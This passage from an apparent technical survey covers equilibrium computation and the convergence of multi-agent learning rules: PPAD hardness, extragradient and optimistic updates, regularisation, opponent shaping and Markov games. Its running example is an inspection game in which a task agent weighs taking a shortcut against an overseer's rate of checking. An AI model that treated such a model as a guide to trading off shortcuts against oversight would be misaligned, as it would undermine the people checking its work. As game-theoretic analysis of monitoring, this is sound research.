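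End-of-line is difficult because the network is so large. Its nodes are the 2ᵐ strings of m bits, and two small circuits compute the next and the previous node. Following the line always reaches an end but can take exponentially many steps. PPAD consists of the problems that one can translate into end-of-line in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

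Finding a Nash equilibrium is also a problem of this kind, because Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists without showing where it is. In the mid-2000s, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that the problem is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is in PPAD and that a fast algorithm for it could be used to solve every other problem in PPAD quickly. Chen and Deng then proved the same for games with two agents. The problem remains PPAD-complete if the algorithm may return an ε-equilibrium, as long as ε must shrink as an inverse power of the game's size.

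If P = PPAD, all these problems have polynomial-time algorithms. Most researchers doubt that P = PPAD, but nobody has disproved it. Some of the evidence against it comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several such proofs, including one from 2022 by Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues, which shows that PPAD is hard if two problems used in encryption are hard.

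This limits learning rules of every kind. Suppose a deterministic rule computes each update in polynomial time and reaches such an approximate equilibrium of every two-agent game after polynomially many updates. Simulating both agents on one computer would then solve a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time, so P would equal PPAD. The argument applies even if the agents have memory or tell each other their payoffs. A similar argument covers randomised rules if randomised algorithms cannot solve PPAD-complete problems in polynomial time. Neither argument applies to zero-sum games, where linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. The limit also concerns the worst case among large games, so it does not rule out easy cases such as the inspection game, whose equilibrium can be found in two lines of algebra.

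### Convergent rules that are too hard to compute

That argument leaves room for a rule whose steps are cheap but very numerous. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, ask whether such a rule exists. They first separate three kinds of convergence, from weakest to strongest:

- Every starting point leads to a Nash equilibrium.
- In addition, some measure of progress, called a Lyapunov function, falls whenever the agents are not at an equilibrium.
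- In addition, the agents stay put at every equilibrium, and the Lyapunov function has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other, such as those on the loop.

The theorem of Milionis and colleagues rules out only the strongest of the three kinds of convergence, and only in a degenerate game. A learning rule that moves straight toward one chosen equilibrium achieves the two weaker kinds in every game.

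Biggar and colleagues call a learning rule locally tractable if a computer can calculate its next step from any pair of policies in polynomial time. A rule that heads straight for an equilibrium is not locally tractable unless P = PPAD. If it were, calculating one step from a single pair of policies would give a line with an equilibrium on it. Biggar and colleagues prove that a computer can find the equilibria on a given line in polynomial time, because the line passes through few combinations of actions in use and each combination leaves a simple system of equations to solve. Calculating one step would therefore be enough to find an equilibrium in polynomial time.

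Their other convergent rule is less direct and applies to non-degenerate games, which always have an odd number of equilibria. It uses parallel walls to divide the space of policies into regions, assigns one equilibrium to each region, and bends the motion near the walls to keep it continuous. If the game has just one equilibrium, every step points straight at it. If there are several, a step from a random starting point almost surely points at none of them. If steps could be computed in polynomial time, a randomised algorithm could therefore use them to test whether a game has more than one equilibrium. That problem is NP-hard, so randomised algorithms could then solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which few researchers believe is possible.

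More generally, Biggar and colleagues also prove that if a rule's steps and its Lyapunov function were both easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would become a local search, which keeps making improvements until none is left. PPAD would then equal CLS, the overlap between PPAD and the class of local search problems, but researchers generally believe that CLS is smaller.

Their Impossibility Conjecture is that, even without a Lyapunov function, a locally tractable rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game would imply P = PPAD. This is hard to prove because a locally tractable rule might need exponentially many steps, so it does not immediately give a fast algorithm. The usual kind of proof would query the rule at polynomially many points and work out an equilibrium from the answers, without examining how the rule computes them.

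Biggar and colleagues show that this approach fails, using a contest between a prover who asks the queries and an adversary who answers them. The adversary answers each query with a tiny step of a standard dynamic that shifts probability toward actions with above-average payoffs. The prover could have computed these steps alone, so the answers give it no new information. Afterwards, the adversary can describe a convergent rule that fits every answer. This rule follows the standard dynamic at the queried points and moves toward a fixed equilibrium almost everywhere else. If P ≠ PPAD, the adversary can always win the contest.

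Nobody has ruled out a deterministic rule that needs little computation per step and converges, slowly, in every game. The main evidence against such a rule is that nobody has found one in seventy years of searching. Biggar and colleagues propose replacing Nash equilibrium as the prediction with the long-run behaviour of the replicator dynamics, but their proposal relies on an unproved conjecture that this behaviour can be computed efficiently.

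### Independent learners in Markov games

In a game with one state, agents reach a coarse correlated equilibrium whenever their average regret vanishes. This does not carry over to games with many states. Yorulmaz and colleagues cite a proof that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, in which policies depend only on the current state, is PPAD-hard (at least as hard as every problem in PPAD) for discounted general-sum Markov games. The difficulty can be seen in games where agents take turns, because only one agent acts in each state, which leaves nothing to correlate and makes a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium a Nash equilibrium. Yorulmaz and colleagues also cite a PPAD-hardness result for independent agents that try to achieve vanishing regret in episodes of fixed length.

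Yorulmaz and colleagues avoid these results by allowing policies that change from step to step within an episode. They give what appears to be the first algorithm for fully independent learners with a subexponential guarantee in all discounted general-sum Markov games. Each step's policy has its own learning rate, lower for early steps and higher for late ones, so the mix of states that the late policies face changes slowly.

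For episodes of H steps, the bound on the error remaining after T episodes is proportional to T^(−3/(3H+1)). Halving this bound takes about 2.5 times as many episodes when H = 1 and about 1,300 times as many when H = 10.

Discounting limits H, the number of steps that matter, because rewards far in the future count for little. For a target error ε, H grows only with log(1/ε), so the number of episodes grows roughly like (1/ε)^(log(1/ε)). This rate is called quasi-polynomial, which means it is faster than any fixed power of 1/ε but much slower than exponential growth.

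The guarantee is of theoretical interest only. With γ = 0.9, costs between 0 and 1 per step, and a target error of 0.1, the first 51 steps matter. For two agents with two actions each, the theorem's upper bound is then more than 10⁴⁰⁰ episodes, though real runs might need far fewer. The guarantee also covers only the mixture of all policy pairs held during training, not the final pair. The basic version assumes that each agent learns the exact value of every action after each episode. A second version estimates these values from the agent's own experience and requires every state to come up often enough.

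Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that, for every fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a mixture of polynomially many policy pairs that is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, if the allowed error shrinks as a certain power of the game's size. This lower bound applies to learners that train for polynomially many episodes, because they produce such mixtures. It also applies to a central algorithm that sees the whole game, so better communication between the agents would not help.

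The proof turns a one-shot game into a Markov game in which the agents play it repeatedly. Suppose an algorithm returns a short list of policy pairs for this Markov game. An agent could watch its partner's first moves, work out which pair on the list is in use, and play a best response from then on. This would increase its reward unless the list contained something close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, so an algorithm that returns a valid list also finds such an equilibrium.

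Because of discounting, the repetition can last only a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the game's size, and in that time the list gives an equilibrium only up to a constant error. Algorithms that run in quasi-polynomial time can already find an equilibrium with constant error, so the assumption P ≠ PPAD is too weak to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Yorulmaz and colleagues therefore assume that the end-of-line problem takes exponential time, which is known as "ETH for PPAD".

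### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

The original Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is about a different problem, 3-SAT, which asks whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. According to ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it separately in October 2026. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the satisfying assignments, and its proof has been formalised in Lean. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

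This also refutes the strict form of ETH for PPAD, which says that end-of-line takes at least 2^(cn) steps on circuits of size n, for some constant c > 0. One can write the condition "this node is an end of a line" as a 3-SAT formula with a constant number of variables per gate. The new algorithm can then find an end in fewer steps than the strict form allows. Yorulmaz and colleagues state their assumption in the strict form, so it is false as written.

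Their lower bound still holds under a slightly weaker assumption. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) uses the form of ETH for PPAD that Aviad Rubinstein stated in 2016, which allows the exponent to be smaller than n by some power of log n as a factor. The new 3-SAT algorithm reduces the exponent by less than a factor of √log n, so it does not refute this form. Rubinstein's form implies that finding a Nash equilibrium with a certain constant error takes more than polynomial time, which is the only consequence of ETH for PPAD that Yorulmaz and colleagues need.

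Even if Rubinstein's form also turns out to be false, the lower bound still holds unless someone finds an algorithm that solves end-of-line problems of size n in roughly 2^O(√n) steps, far fewer than the new 3-SAT algorithm needs. His proof translates such a problem into a game with roughly 2^√n actions per agent, so a polynomial-time algorithm for these games would solve end-of-line that fast.

None of the other results in this section depends on ETH. The theorems of Hart and Mas-Colell and of Milionis and colleagues, and the quasi-polynomial algorithm, need no computational assumptions. The PPAD-hardness results are proved unconditionally, and they rule out polynomial-time algorithms as long as P ≠ PPAD. The new 3-SAT algorithm does not cast doubt on that assumption, because it is far from polynomial time. It also has no practical effect on equilibrium computation. According to Szeider,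 in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

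## Update rules that make the final policies converge

Alternating updates stop the policies in the inspection game from spiralling outward, but the policies keep circling, so the final ones still depend on when training stops. To converge, the updates must also pull the policies inward, which ordinary gradients do not do. Researchers have tried to add this pull by predicting the next gradient, penalising distance from a reference policy, giving the agents different learning speeds, or differentiating through the other agent's learning.

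### Extragradient and optimistic updates

Korpelevich published the extragradient method in 1976. Both agents take a trial step and measure their slopes at the trial point. They then go back and take the real step with those slopes. In the inspection game, with step size η, the trial point is

p′ = p + η(1 − 4q) and q′ = q + η(4p − 1),

and the real step is

p_new = p + η(1 − 4q′) and q_new = q + η(4p′ − 1).

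With η = 0.05, p = 0.5 and q = 0.25, an ordinary step raises q to 0.3 but leaves p at 0.5, because the task agent's slope is zero at q = 0.25. The extragradient step uses the slope at q′ = 0.3, which is −0.2, so p falls to 0.49. This reduces the distance from equilibrium from 0.25 to about 0.245, whereas the ordinary step increases it to about 0.255.

Each extragradient step multiplies the distance by √(1 − 16η² + 256η⁴), which is 0.9806 at η = 0.05. The distance therefore shrinks tenfold in about 118 steps, or nearly four laps. The method converges here for any step size below 0.25.

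*A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) explains the damping by comparing the update with the proximal point method, which uses the slopes at the point where the step ends. A proximal step run backwards is an ordinary step. Since an ordinary step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √1.04, a proximal step divides it by √1.04, which is the same as multiplying it by about 0.9806. Computing a proximal step exactly would require knowing its end point in advance. The trial step gives an easily computed estimate of that point, and in this game the resulting factor differs from the proximal one only in the fifth decimal place.

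The optimistic gradient method, which goes back to Popov in 1980, avoids the second gradient calculation by extrapolating from the previous one. If g_k is an agent's slope at step k, the agent moves by

η[g_k + (g_k − g_{k−1})] = η(2g_k − g_{k−1}).

At η = 0.05, this multiplies the distance by about 0.979 per step, so the distance falls tenfold in about 108 steps. That takes about 108 gradient calculations per agent, compared with about 236 for extragradient. The largest step size that works is smaller, at about 0.144.

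Neither method contradicts Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, which covers uncoupled rules without memory. Extragradient is not uncoupled, because the task agent's real step depends on q′, which depends on the overseer's payoffs. The optimistic method uses memory.

Both methods damp the rotation only weakly when steps are small. Each step reduces the distance to the equilibrium by an amount proportional to η², so halving the step size quadruples the number of steps needed. In larger games, the slowest rotation determines how many steps are needed, because the fastest one limits the step size. For zero-sum games without limits on the parameters, Mokhtari and colleagues bound the number of steps by a multiple of κ log(1/ε), where ε is the target error and κ is the squared ratio of the fastest rotation speed to the slowest. If one part of a game rotates ten times as fast as another, κ is 100.

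Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which makes the analysis harder. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, proved that both methods, run with a constant step size in any zero-sum game, reduce the exploitability of the final policies at least as fast as 1/√T after T steps. No better general rate is possible for these methods. The usual measures of progress can rise from one step to the next, so they instead tracked the length of the slope vector after removing any part that points out of the allowed region. Their original proof that this length never rises under extragradient relies on an identity in 27 variables that they found by computer search. Faster, exponential rates also hold in zero-sum games, but their constants depend on the game and can be extremely poor.

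*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) covers the inspection game, which is harmonic but not zero-sum. A game is harmonic if each action can be given a positive weight such that, in every cell of the payoff table, the weighted gains from all one-agent switches add up to zero. In the inspection game, the weights are 3 for complying and for not checking, and 1 for the shortcut and for checking. For example, when the overseer checks a shortcut, the task agent would gain 3 by complying and the overseer would lose 3 by not checking. Both switches have weight 3, so the weighted gains cancel. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that optimistic and extragradient versions of follow the regularised leader converge exponentially in harmonic games, under a mild condition that always holds with two agents. The exponent is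 proportional to η², as in the calculation above. The ordinary versions move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate.

### Why some optimistic methods are slow

Optimism can also be added to multiplicative weights, which uses running totals of past payoffs. Theorists have often preferred this version because its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. However, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) showed that its final policies can remain exploitable for an arbitrarily long time. For every small δ, the paper gives a zero-sum game with two actions per agent in which exploitability is still above a fixed constant after about 1/δ rounds. Therefore, no bound that depends only on the number of actions and rounds can guarantee convergence.

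Their game works like an inspection game in which a check barely lowers the overseer's payoff. Suppose a check lowers it by 0.04 instead of 1, so that the equilibrium is p = 1/100 and q = 1/4. If checks are common at first, p soon falls close to 0. The overseer then gains only 0.04 for each check it drops, so q falls slowly while the task agent's running total builds up against the shortcut. Once q falls below 1/4, the shortcut is the better choice again, but the total takes so long to reverse that q is far below 1/4 by then.

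Optimistic gradient steps avoid this because the limit at p = 0 discards the excess, so p starts to rise as soon as q is below 1/4. Cai and colleagues call such a rule forgetful. They prove that the lack of forgetting slows optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader with all the usual regularisers, at least with fixed step sizes. In one of their runs, with δ = 0.01, a probability came so close to 1 that the simulation needed 1,000 digits of precision. The result also fits a long-standing observation that, in poker solvers, a forgetful version of the regret matching algorithm performs far better than the original despite similar regret guarantees.

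Optimistic multiplicative weights is also slow near the equilibrium. At η = 0.05, it takes about 3,300 steps to shrink a small error tenfold in the original inspection game, and about 62,000 in the version with cheap checks. Optimistic gradient takes 108 steps in both games, once the pair is close enough to equilibrium that p stays above 0.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, trace this to the shape of the map from totals to probabilities. The map is almost flat near probabilities of 0 or 1, so the probabilities barely change between steps. Successive gradients are then nearly equal, and the optimistic correction, which is their difference, almost vanishes. In games with a single equilibrium that uses every action, the number of steps needed can grow exponentially in 1/δ, where δ is now the smallest equilibrium probability.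 They prove a matching lower bound, so a better analysis cannot remove this dependence. δ is small when, at equilibrium, an overseer rarely checks or a task agent rarely cheats.

Some checkpoints may still be good. For two-action games with such an equilibrium, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* that the best of the first T policy pairs has exploitability of order at most T^(−1/6). Lazarsfeld and colleagues improved this bound to about T^(−1/2). But the average exploitability of all T pairs can be as high as order 1/log T. A developer who can measure exploitability could therefore pick out a good checkpoint, while one who stops at an arbitrary time might get a bad one. Even a checkpoint with low exploitability may have probabilities far from those of the equilibrium.

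### Pulling each policy toward a reference

A penalty for leaving a reference policy adds the inward pull directly. Suppose training subtracts (1/2)(p − 1/2)² from the task agent's payoff and (1/2)(q − 1/2)² from the overseer's. The slopes become

1 − 4q − (p − 1/2) and 4p − 1 − (q − 1/2).

Both are zero at p ≈ 0.206 and q ≈ 0.324, and learning spirals into this point. When both agents update simultaneously with a step size of 0.05, the distance to it shrinks tenfold in about 78 steps.

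The pair now converges to the equilibrium of a different game. In the original game, the exploitability at this point is about 0.12, because the task agent would gain by never taking the shortcut and the overseer would gain by never checking. The shift happens to help the overseer, whose payoff is −0.88 instead of −1, but a different reference could hurt it. A weaker penalty shifts the resting point less but also damps less. With a tenth of the penalty, the point lies 0.009 from the original equilibrium instead of 0.086, but a tenfold reduction takes about 7,400 steps even with the best step size.

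Moving the reference avoids this trade-off. After the pair has settled, the developer makes the resting point the new reference and continues training with the same penalty. Each round divides the remaining error by √17 ≈ 4.1:

| Round | p | q | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reference | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.354 |
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.324 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.244 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.245 | 0.005 |

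With rounds of 150 steps, which are long enough for the pair to settle almost completely, reaching the last row takes 450 steps.

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, developed this method for zero-sum games such as poker, in which agents have private information. Their penalty on an action is τ log(π(a)/μ(a)), where π is the current policy, μ the reference and τ the strength of the penalty. Each agent also receives the other's penalty as a bonus, which keeps the game zero-sum. Without the penalty, multiplicative weights in continuous time keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an interior equilibrium constant. With it, the divergence D from the new equilibrium satisfies

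dD/dt ≤ −τD,

so it shrinks exponentially. They also prove that each change of reference brings the policies closer to an equilibrium of the original game, by at least the divergence between the new reference and the old one.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same loop to a deep neural network called DeepNash. Stratego is a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. DeepNash learned it by self-play alone, without searching ahead during games, and reached the level of human experts.

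Magnetic mirror descent combines the penalty with a limit on the size of each update. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call the reference ρ a magnet and use the update

π_new(a) ∝ [π(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · exp(ηQ(a))]^(1/(1+αη)),

where Q(a) is the estimated value of action a and α is the strength of the pull. The outer exponent makes the rule forgetful. With α = 1 and η = 0.05, it divides the weight of every past payoff by 1.05 at each step, so the influence of a payoff halves in about 14 steps. In zero-sum games with a single decision per agent, a uniform magnet gives exponential convergence to a quantal response equilibrium, provided that η is at most α/L². The constant L measures how strongly each agent's policy affects the other's payoffs. At α = 0 the guarantee disappears. Sokota and colleagues also applied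 the update separately at each decision in small card and board games, where it performed about as well as a leading specialised algorithm, although their theorem does not cover that version.

Some older exploration rules have the same effect. In Boltzmann Q-learning, an agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), where the temperature T sets the amount of exploration. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, study its continuous-time version. For the inspection game, writing s for log[p/(1 − p)] and r for log[q/(1 − q)], it gives

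ds/dt = 1 − 4q − Ts and dr/dt = 4p − 1 − Tr.

The terms −Ts and −Tr make old preferences decay, so any region of starting points shrinks over time. With two actions per agent, this rules out closed loops, and learning always converges. Shrinkage alone doesn't rule out closed loops when there are more actions. The resting point is the quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1/T.

Kianercy and Galstyan also found that exploration can change the number of resting points. A game like the meeting-place game can have three when exploration is low but only one when it is high, so a gradual change in temperature can cause a sudden change in behaviour. If the agents explore at different rates, some games with a single Nash equilibrium gain extra resting points that don't correspond to any equilibrium.

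The penalty can also fade out gradually, which is useful when each agent sees only the noisy payoffs of its own actions. Zhang (2026) reports in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* that Fiegel and colleagues used a penalty that grows steeply near the edges of the policy space to show that exploitability in one-state zero-sum games can fall roughly as t^(−1/4) after t rounds. At that rate, halving exploitability takes 16 times as many rounds. Zhang extends the rate to games with many states.

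### Learning speeds and leader-follower gradients

Training one agent much faster than the other does not make the policies converge in the inspection game. The method is meant to let the fast agent settle before the slow one moves, but the task agent's best response jumps between 0 and 1. Each agent's payoff is linear in its own probability, so changing the learning rates only stretches the loop that the policies follow.

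Even a little curvature changes this. Suppose only the task agent has the penalty (1/2)(p − 1/2)². With small steps, the two policies now converge at any ratio of learning speeds. They spiral inward unless the task agent learns at least 64 times as fast as the overseer. At that ratio or higher, they converge without rotating: the shortcut rate p follows its best response, 3/2 − 4q, while q moves to its resting value of 5/16.

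A difference in learning speed can also decide whether a resting point is stable. Suppose agent 1 controls x, agent 2 controls y, and the slopes of their payoffs in their own variables are x − 2y and 2x − y/2. The pair spirals away from x = y = 0 at equal speeds, but spirals in if agent 2 learns four times as fast. That point is not a Nash equilibrium, because agent 1 would do better at any other x if y stayed at 0. But agent 1 would commit to x = 0 as a Stackelberg leader, since agent 2 responds with y = 4x. Chasnov and colleagues also find that unequal rates tend to favour the slower learner, which fits the idea that the slower agent acts as a leader.

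Leader-follower gradients build this in by adding the effect of the follower's response to the leader's gradient. In a zero-sum game the extra term is zero once the follower has reached a smooth best response, so a fast follower is enough. In a general-sum game the term can matter a great deal. Let the overseer lead, with the same penalty on the task agent. Ordinary gradients with a fast task agent end at q = 5/16 and p = 1/4, where the overseer gets −1. For q between 1/8 and 3/8, the leader's full slope is

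(4p − 1) + (−4)(−4 + 4q) = 21 − 32q,

where −4 is the change in p per unit of q, and −4 + 4q is the change in the overseer's payoff per unit of p. This slope stays positive until q = 3/8, where p reaches 0. The overseer then gets −0.375.

This works only because the penalty smooths the task agent's response, which would otherwise be a step function. The drawback is a checking rate of 3/8, when slightly more than 1/4 would deter an unpenalised task agent. In a large model, the leader must also estimate how the follower's trained parameters depend on the leader's parameters. This estimate requires second derivatives of the follower's objective and is wrong if the follower has not converged.

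### Looking ahead through the other agent's learning

Opponent shaping needs no converged follower, because it looks only one or a few updates ahead. Foerster and colleagues introduced the first well-known version in 2017 under the name LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness). If the agents have parameters θ₁ and θ₂, agent 1 increases

u₁(θ₁, θ₂ + α ∂u₂/∂θ₂),

its payoff after an ordinary gradient step of size α by agent 2. That step depends on θ₁, so the gradient includes agent 1's influence on it.

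In the inspection game, with x = p − 1/4 and y = q − 1/4, the agents' slopes become

−4y − 32αx − 4α and 4x − 32αy + 12α.

The terms −32αx and −32αy damp the rotation. The constants move the resting point. Taking fewer shortcuts makes the overseer check less, and checking more makes the task agent take fewer shortcuts, so lookahead rewards both changes. At α = 0.05 the result depends strongly on who looks ahead:

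| Who looks ahead | p (shortcut) | q (check) | Task agent's payoff | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task agent only | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1 |
| Overseer only | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.26 | about 0 | about −0.57 |

None of these is a Nash equilibrium. The exploitability is about 0.15 in each row. If the agents switched back to ordinary gradients, they would start circling again. LOLA also needs the other agent's payoffs and parameters, or good estimates of them.

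LOLA's main success was in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two LOLA agents learned to reciprocate cooperation while ordinary learners mostly defected. Its weakness is that each agent expects the other to be an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. Letcher and colleagues pointed out the consequences in 2018 with a game in which the payoffs are

u₁ = 2x − (x + y)² and u₂ = 2y − (x + y)².

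Ordinary learners stop at x + y = 1, and each gets 0 if they started with equal numbers. With α = 0.1, two agents that look ahead stop at x + y ≈ 1.31, and each gets about −0.41. Each raises its number because it predicts that the other will lower its own in response, but neither agent does.

Letcher and colleagues proposed stable opponent shaping, which reduces the shaping term where it would prevent convergence. Some later methods tried to make the two agents' predictions consistent with each other. Others treated the partner's whole learning process as an environment in which to learn a shaping policy. These need no model of the partner's gradient, but they need many complete training runs of the partner.

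Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, use shaping to find weaknesses in cooperative agents. A partner trained only to minimise a cooperative agent's reward learns to sabotage the task, which teaches the agent nothing. They therefore require the partner's policy to be a best response to some policy the agent could have. To enforce this, they train the partner only to maximise its own reward, but alongside a manipulator, a third policy that differentiates through the partner's updates and steers them toward policies that do badly with the agent. They discard the manipulator after training.

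In a small example, ordinary adversarial training leads the partner to an action that gives the agent −1 whatever the agent does. Under the new constraint, the agent learns to mix two actions equally, which guarantees it at least 0.5 on average against any partner that meets the constraint. The partner learns with the manipulator but has to play with the agent, so it may do badly merely because the agent is unfamiliar. Lauffer and colleagues add some training episodes with the real agent to prevent this. The method is designed for robustness, and its constraint does not by itself stop policies from cycling.

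### What large-scale training uses

Among these methods, regularisation has the strongest record in large-scale reinforcement learning. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built Ataraxos, a Stratego system that uses strong regularisation and large updates early in self-play, then reduces both together (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). They say that matching the update size to the regularisation damps cycles and chaos. Training cost a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The system did not adapt during the 20 games, so Niemeijer could look for weaknesses, which makes the result modest evidence of low exploitability. The result does not isolate the effect of regularisation, because Ataraxos also searches during play.

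Strong play does not always require a special update. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with plain policy-gradient self-play. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. They deployed a moving average of the network's parameters, which consistently outperformed the latest parameters. Averaging parameters differs from averaging policies, but recent checkpoints may be similar enough for it to work. In the inspection game, a moving average over roughly the last 100 updates would shrink a steady circle about twentyfold at a step size of 0.05.

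Optimistic updates first attracted attention in deep learning through image generators. In *Training GANs with Optimism*, Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) trained a generator against a network that judges its output, and got better images with an optimistic version of the Adam optimiser than with Adam itself. In reinforcement learning, the evidence for extragradient and optimistic gradients still comes mostly from theory and small games. Noise may be one reason, since the optimistic update's gradient term, 2g_k − g_{k−1}, has five times the variance of a single gradient estimate if the errors are independent. Leader-follower gradients and opponent shaping have also worked mainly in small games and simple simulated environments, although they address general-sum incentives more directly than the other methods.

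## Convergence in environments with states

Most of the convergence proofs for optimistic and regularised updates cover games with a single decision. In a Markov game, an action also affects which state comes next, so each agent has to estimate what later states are worth. Those estimates depend on the other agent's policy in those states, and that policy is still changing.

### How an error in one state misdirects another

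Add a second state to the inspection game. The agents play the game once in state 1. If the overseer misses a shortcut, they move to state 2 and play the same game once more. Any other outcome ends the episode. With subscripts for the states and γ = 0.9, the task agent's value at the start is

V = p₁[(1 − 4q₁) + 0.9(1 − q₁) · p₂(1 − 4q₂)].

The overseer's checking rate in state 1, q₁, now determines both the expected immediate reward for a shortcut, 1 − 4q₁, and the probability that a shortcut leads to state 2, 1 − q₁. The effect on transitions is especially hard to handle. Yorulmaz and colleagues describe an earlier regret bound for independent learners that holds only if the agents affect each other's losses but not transitions.

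Suppose the overseer does not check in state 2 early in training, so the task agent learns to take the shortcut there and to value state 2 at 1. The overseer then raises q₂ to 1/4, which makes state 2 worth 0 whatever the task agent does. If q₁ is 0.3, a shortcut in state 1 is now worth −0.2. The task agent, still using its old value for state 2, estimates the shortcut's value as −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.43, so it raises p₁ when it should lower it.

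Only visits to state 2 can correct the estimate, and those happen only after missed shortcuts. If each visit moves the estimate a tenth of the way to its true value on average, the task agent needs 11 visits before its updates in state 1 go in the right direction. At p₁ = 1/4, that takes about 63 episodes. During those episodes, the overseer is adapting to a shortcut rate based on the outdated estimate.

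### Why the value is not concave

Each agent's payoff is linear in its own probabilities when there is one state, but with several states it contains products of the agent's probabilities in different states. For example, if the overseer never checks, the task agent's value is p₁ + 0.9p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are its probabilities of taking the shortcut in the two states. Always complying gives 0 and always taking the shortcut gives 1.9, but taking it half the time in each state gives 0.725, which is less than their average of 0.95. The value is therefore not concave, and proofs that rely on averaging policies can fail.

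Gradient learning can also get stuck at a poor policy, even against a fixed partner. Let q₁ = 0.3 and q₂ = 0, and start the task agent at p₁ = p₂ = 0. The slope in p₁ is −0.2, and the slope in p₂ is 0 because the task agent never reaches state 2. So the agent stays at a value of 0, although taking the shortcut in both states would give 0.43.

Starting some episodes in state 2 solves this. The task agent then learns to take the shortcut there, and once p₂ exceeds about 0.32, the slope in p₁ becomes positive. More generally, if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, any resting point of one agent's policy gradient is a best response to the fixed partner. This property, called gradient dominance, replaces concavity in most of the proofs below. The resulting bounds get worse when some states are hard to reach.

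### Value iteration and minimax-Q

In 1953, Shapley showed how to solve a zero-sum Markov game when the rewards and transitions are known. Let V(s) be an estimate of agent 1's value in state s. Using it to price the future turns each state into a one-shot game with payoffs

M_s(a, b) = R₁(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′), summed over next states s′.

Shapley's value iteration replaces each V(s) with the minimax value of M_s and repeats. If every V(s′) is within δ of its correct value, every entry of M_s is within γδ of its correct value, and so is the minimax value. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in single-agent value iteration. Solving the final one-shot games gives each agent an equilibrium policy.

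For example, suppose agent 1 hides in one of two places and agent 2 searches one of them. If agent 2 picks the wrong place, agent 1 gets 1 and they play again. Otherwise the game ends. Both agents should choose at random, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the update for agent 1's value is V ← (1 + 0.9V)/2. Starting from V = 0, repeated updates give 0.5, 0.725 and 0.826, and approach 0.909.

Zhang uses a bound that shows what any learner in such a game has to achieve. The exploitability of two policies, from the worst starting state, is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the sum of two errors: the largest exploitability in any of the one-shot games M_s, and the largest change that a round of value iteration would make to any V(s). At γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 20.

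Michael Littman's minimax-Q (1994) learns from experience instead of known rules. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a, b) for each pair of actions and, after each step, updates

Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α[r + γV(s′)],

where r is the reward, α is the step size and V(s′) is the minimax value of the table Q(s′, ·, ·), which the agent finds by linear programming. The target assumes the worst opponent, so it does not shift when the actual opponent changes its policy. This removes the non-stationarity. The estimates converge if the agents keep trying every pair of actions in every state and the step sizes shrink suitably.

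However, the agent must observe the opponent's actions and know that the game is zero-sum. It also keeps playing its minimax policy against a weak opponent, although it could get more reward by exploiting the weakness.

### One fast learner and one slow learner

Independent learners don't use the opponent's actions, but simple versions can cycle. Anne Condon showed in 1990 that this can happen even when the agents know the exact value of every action, whether both improve their policies step by step or both switch directly to best responses. Learning converged when one agent improved its policy step by step and the other played a best response in every episode.

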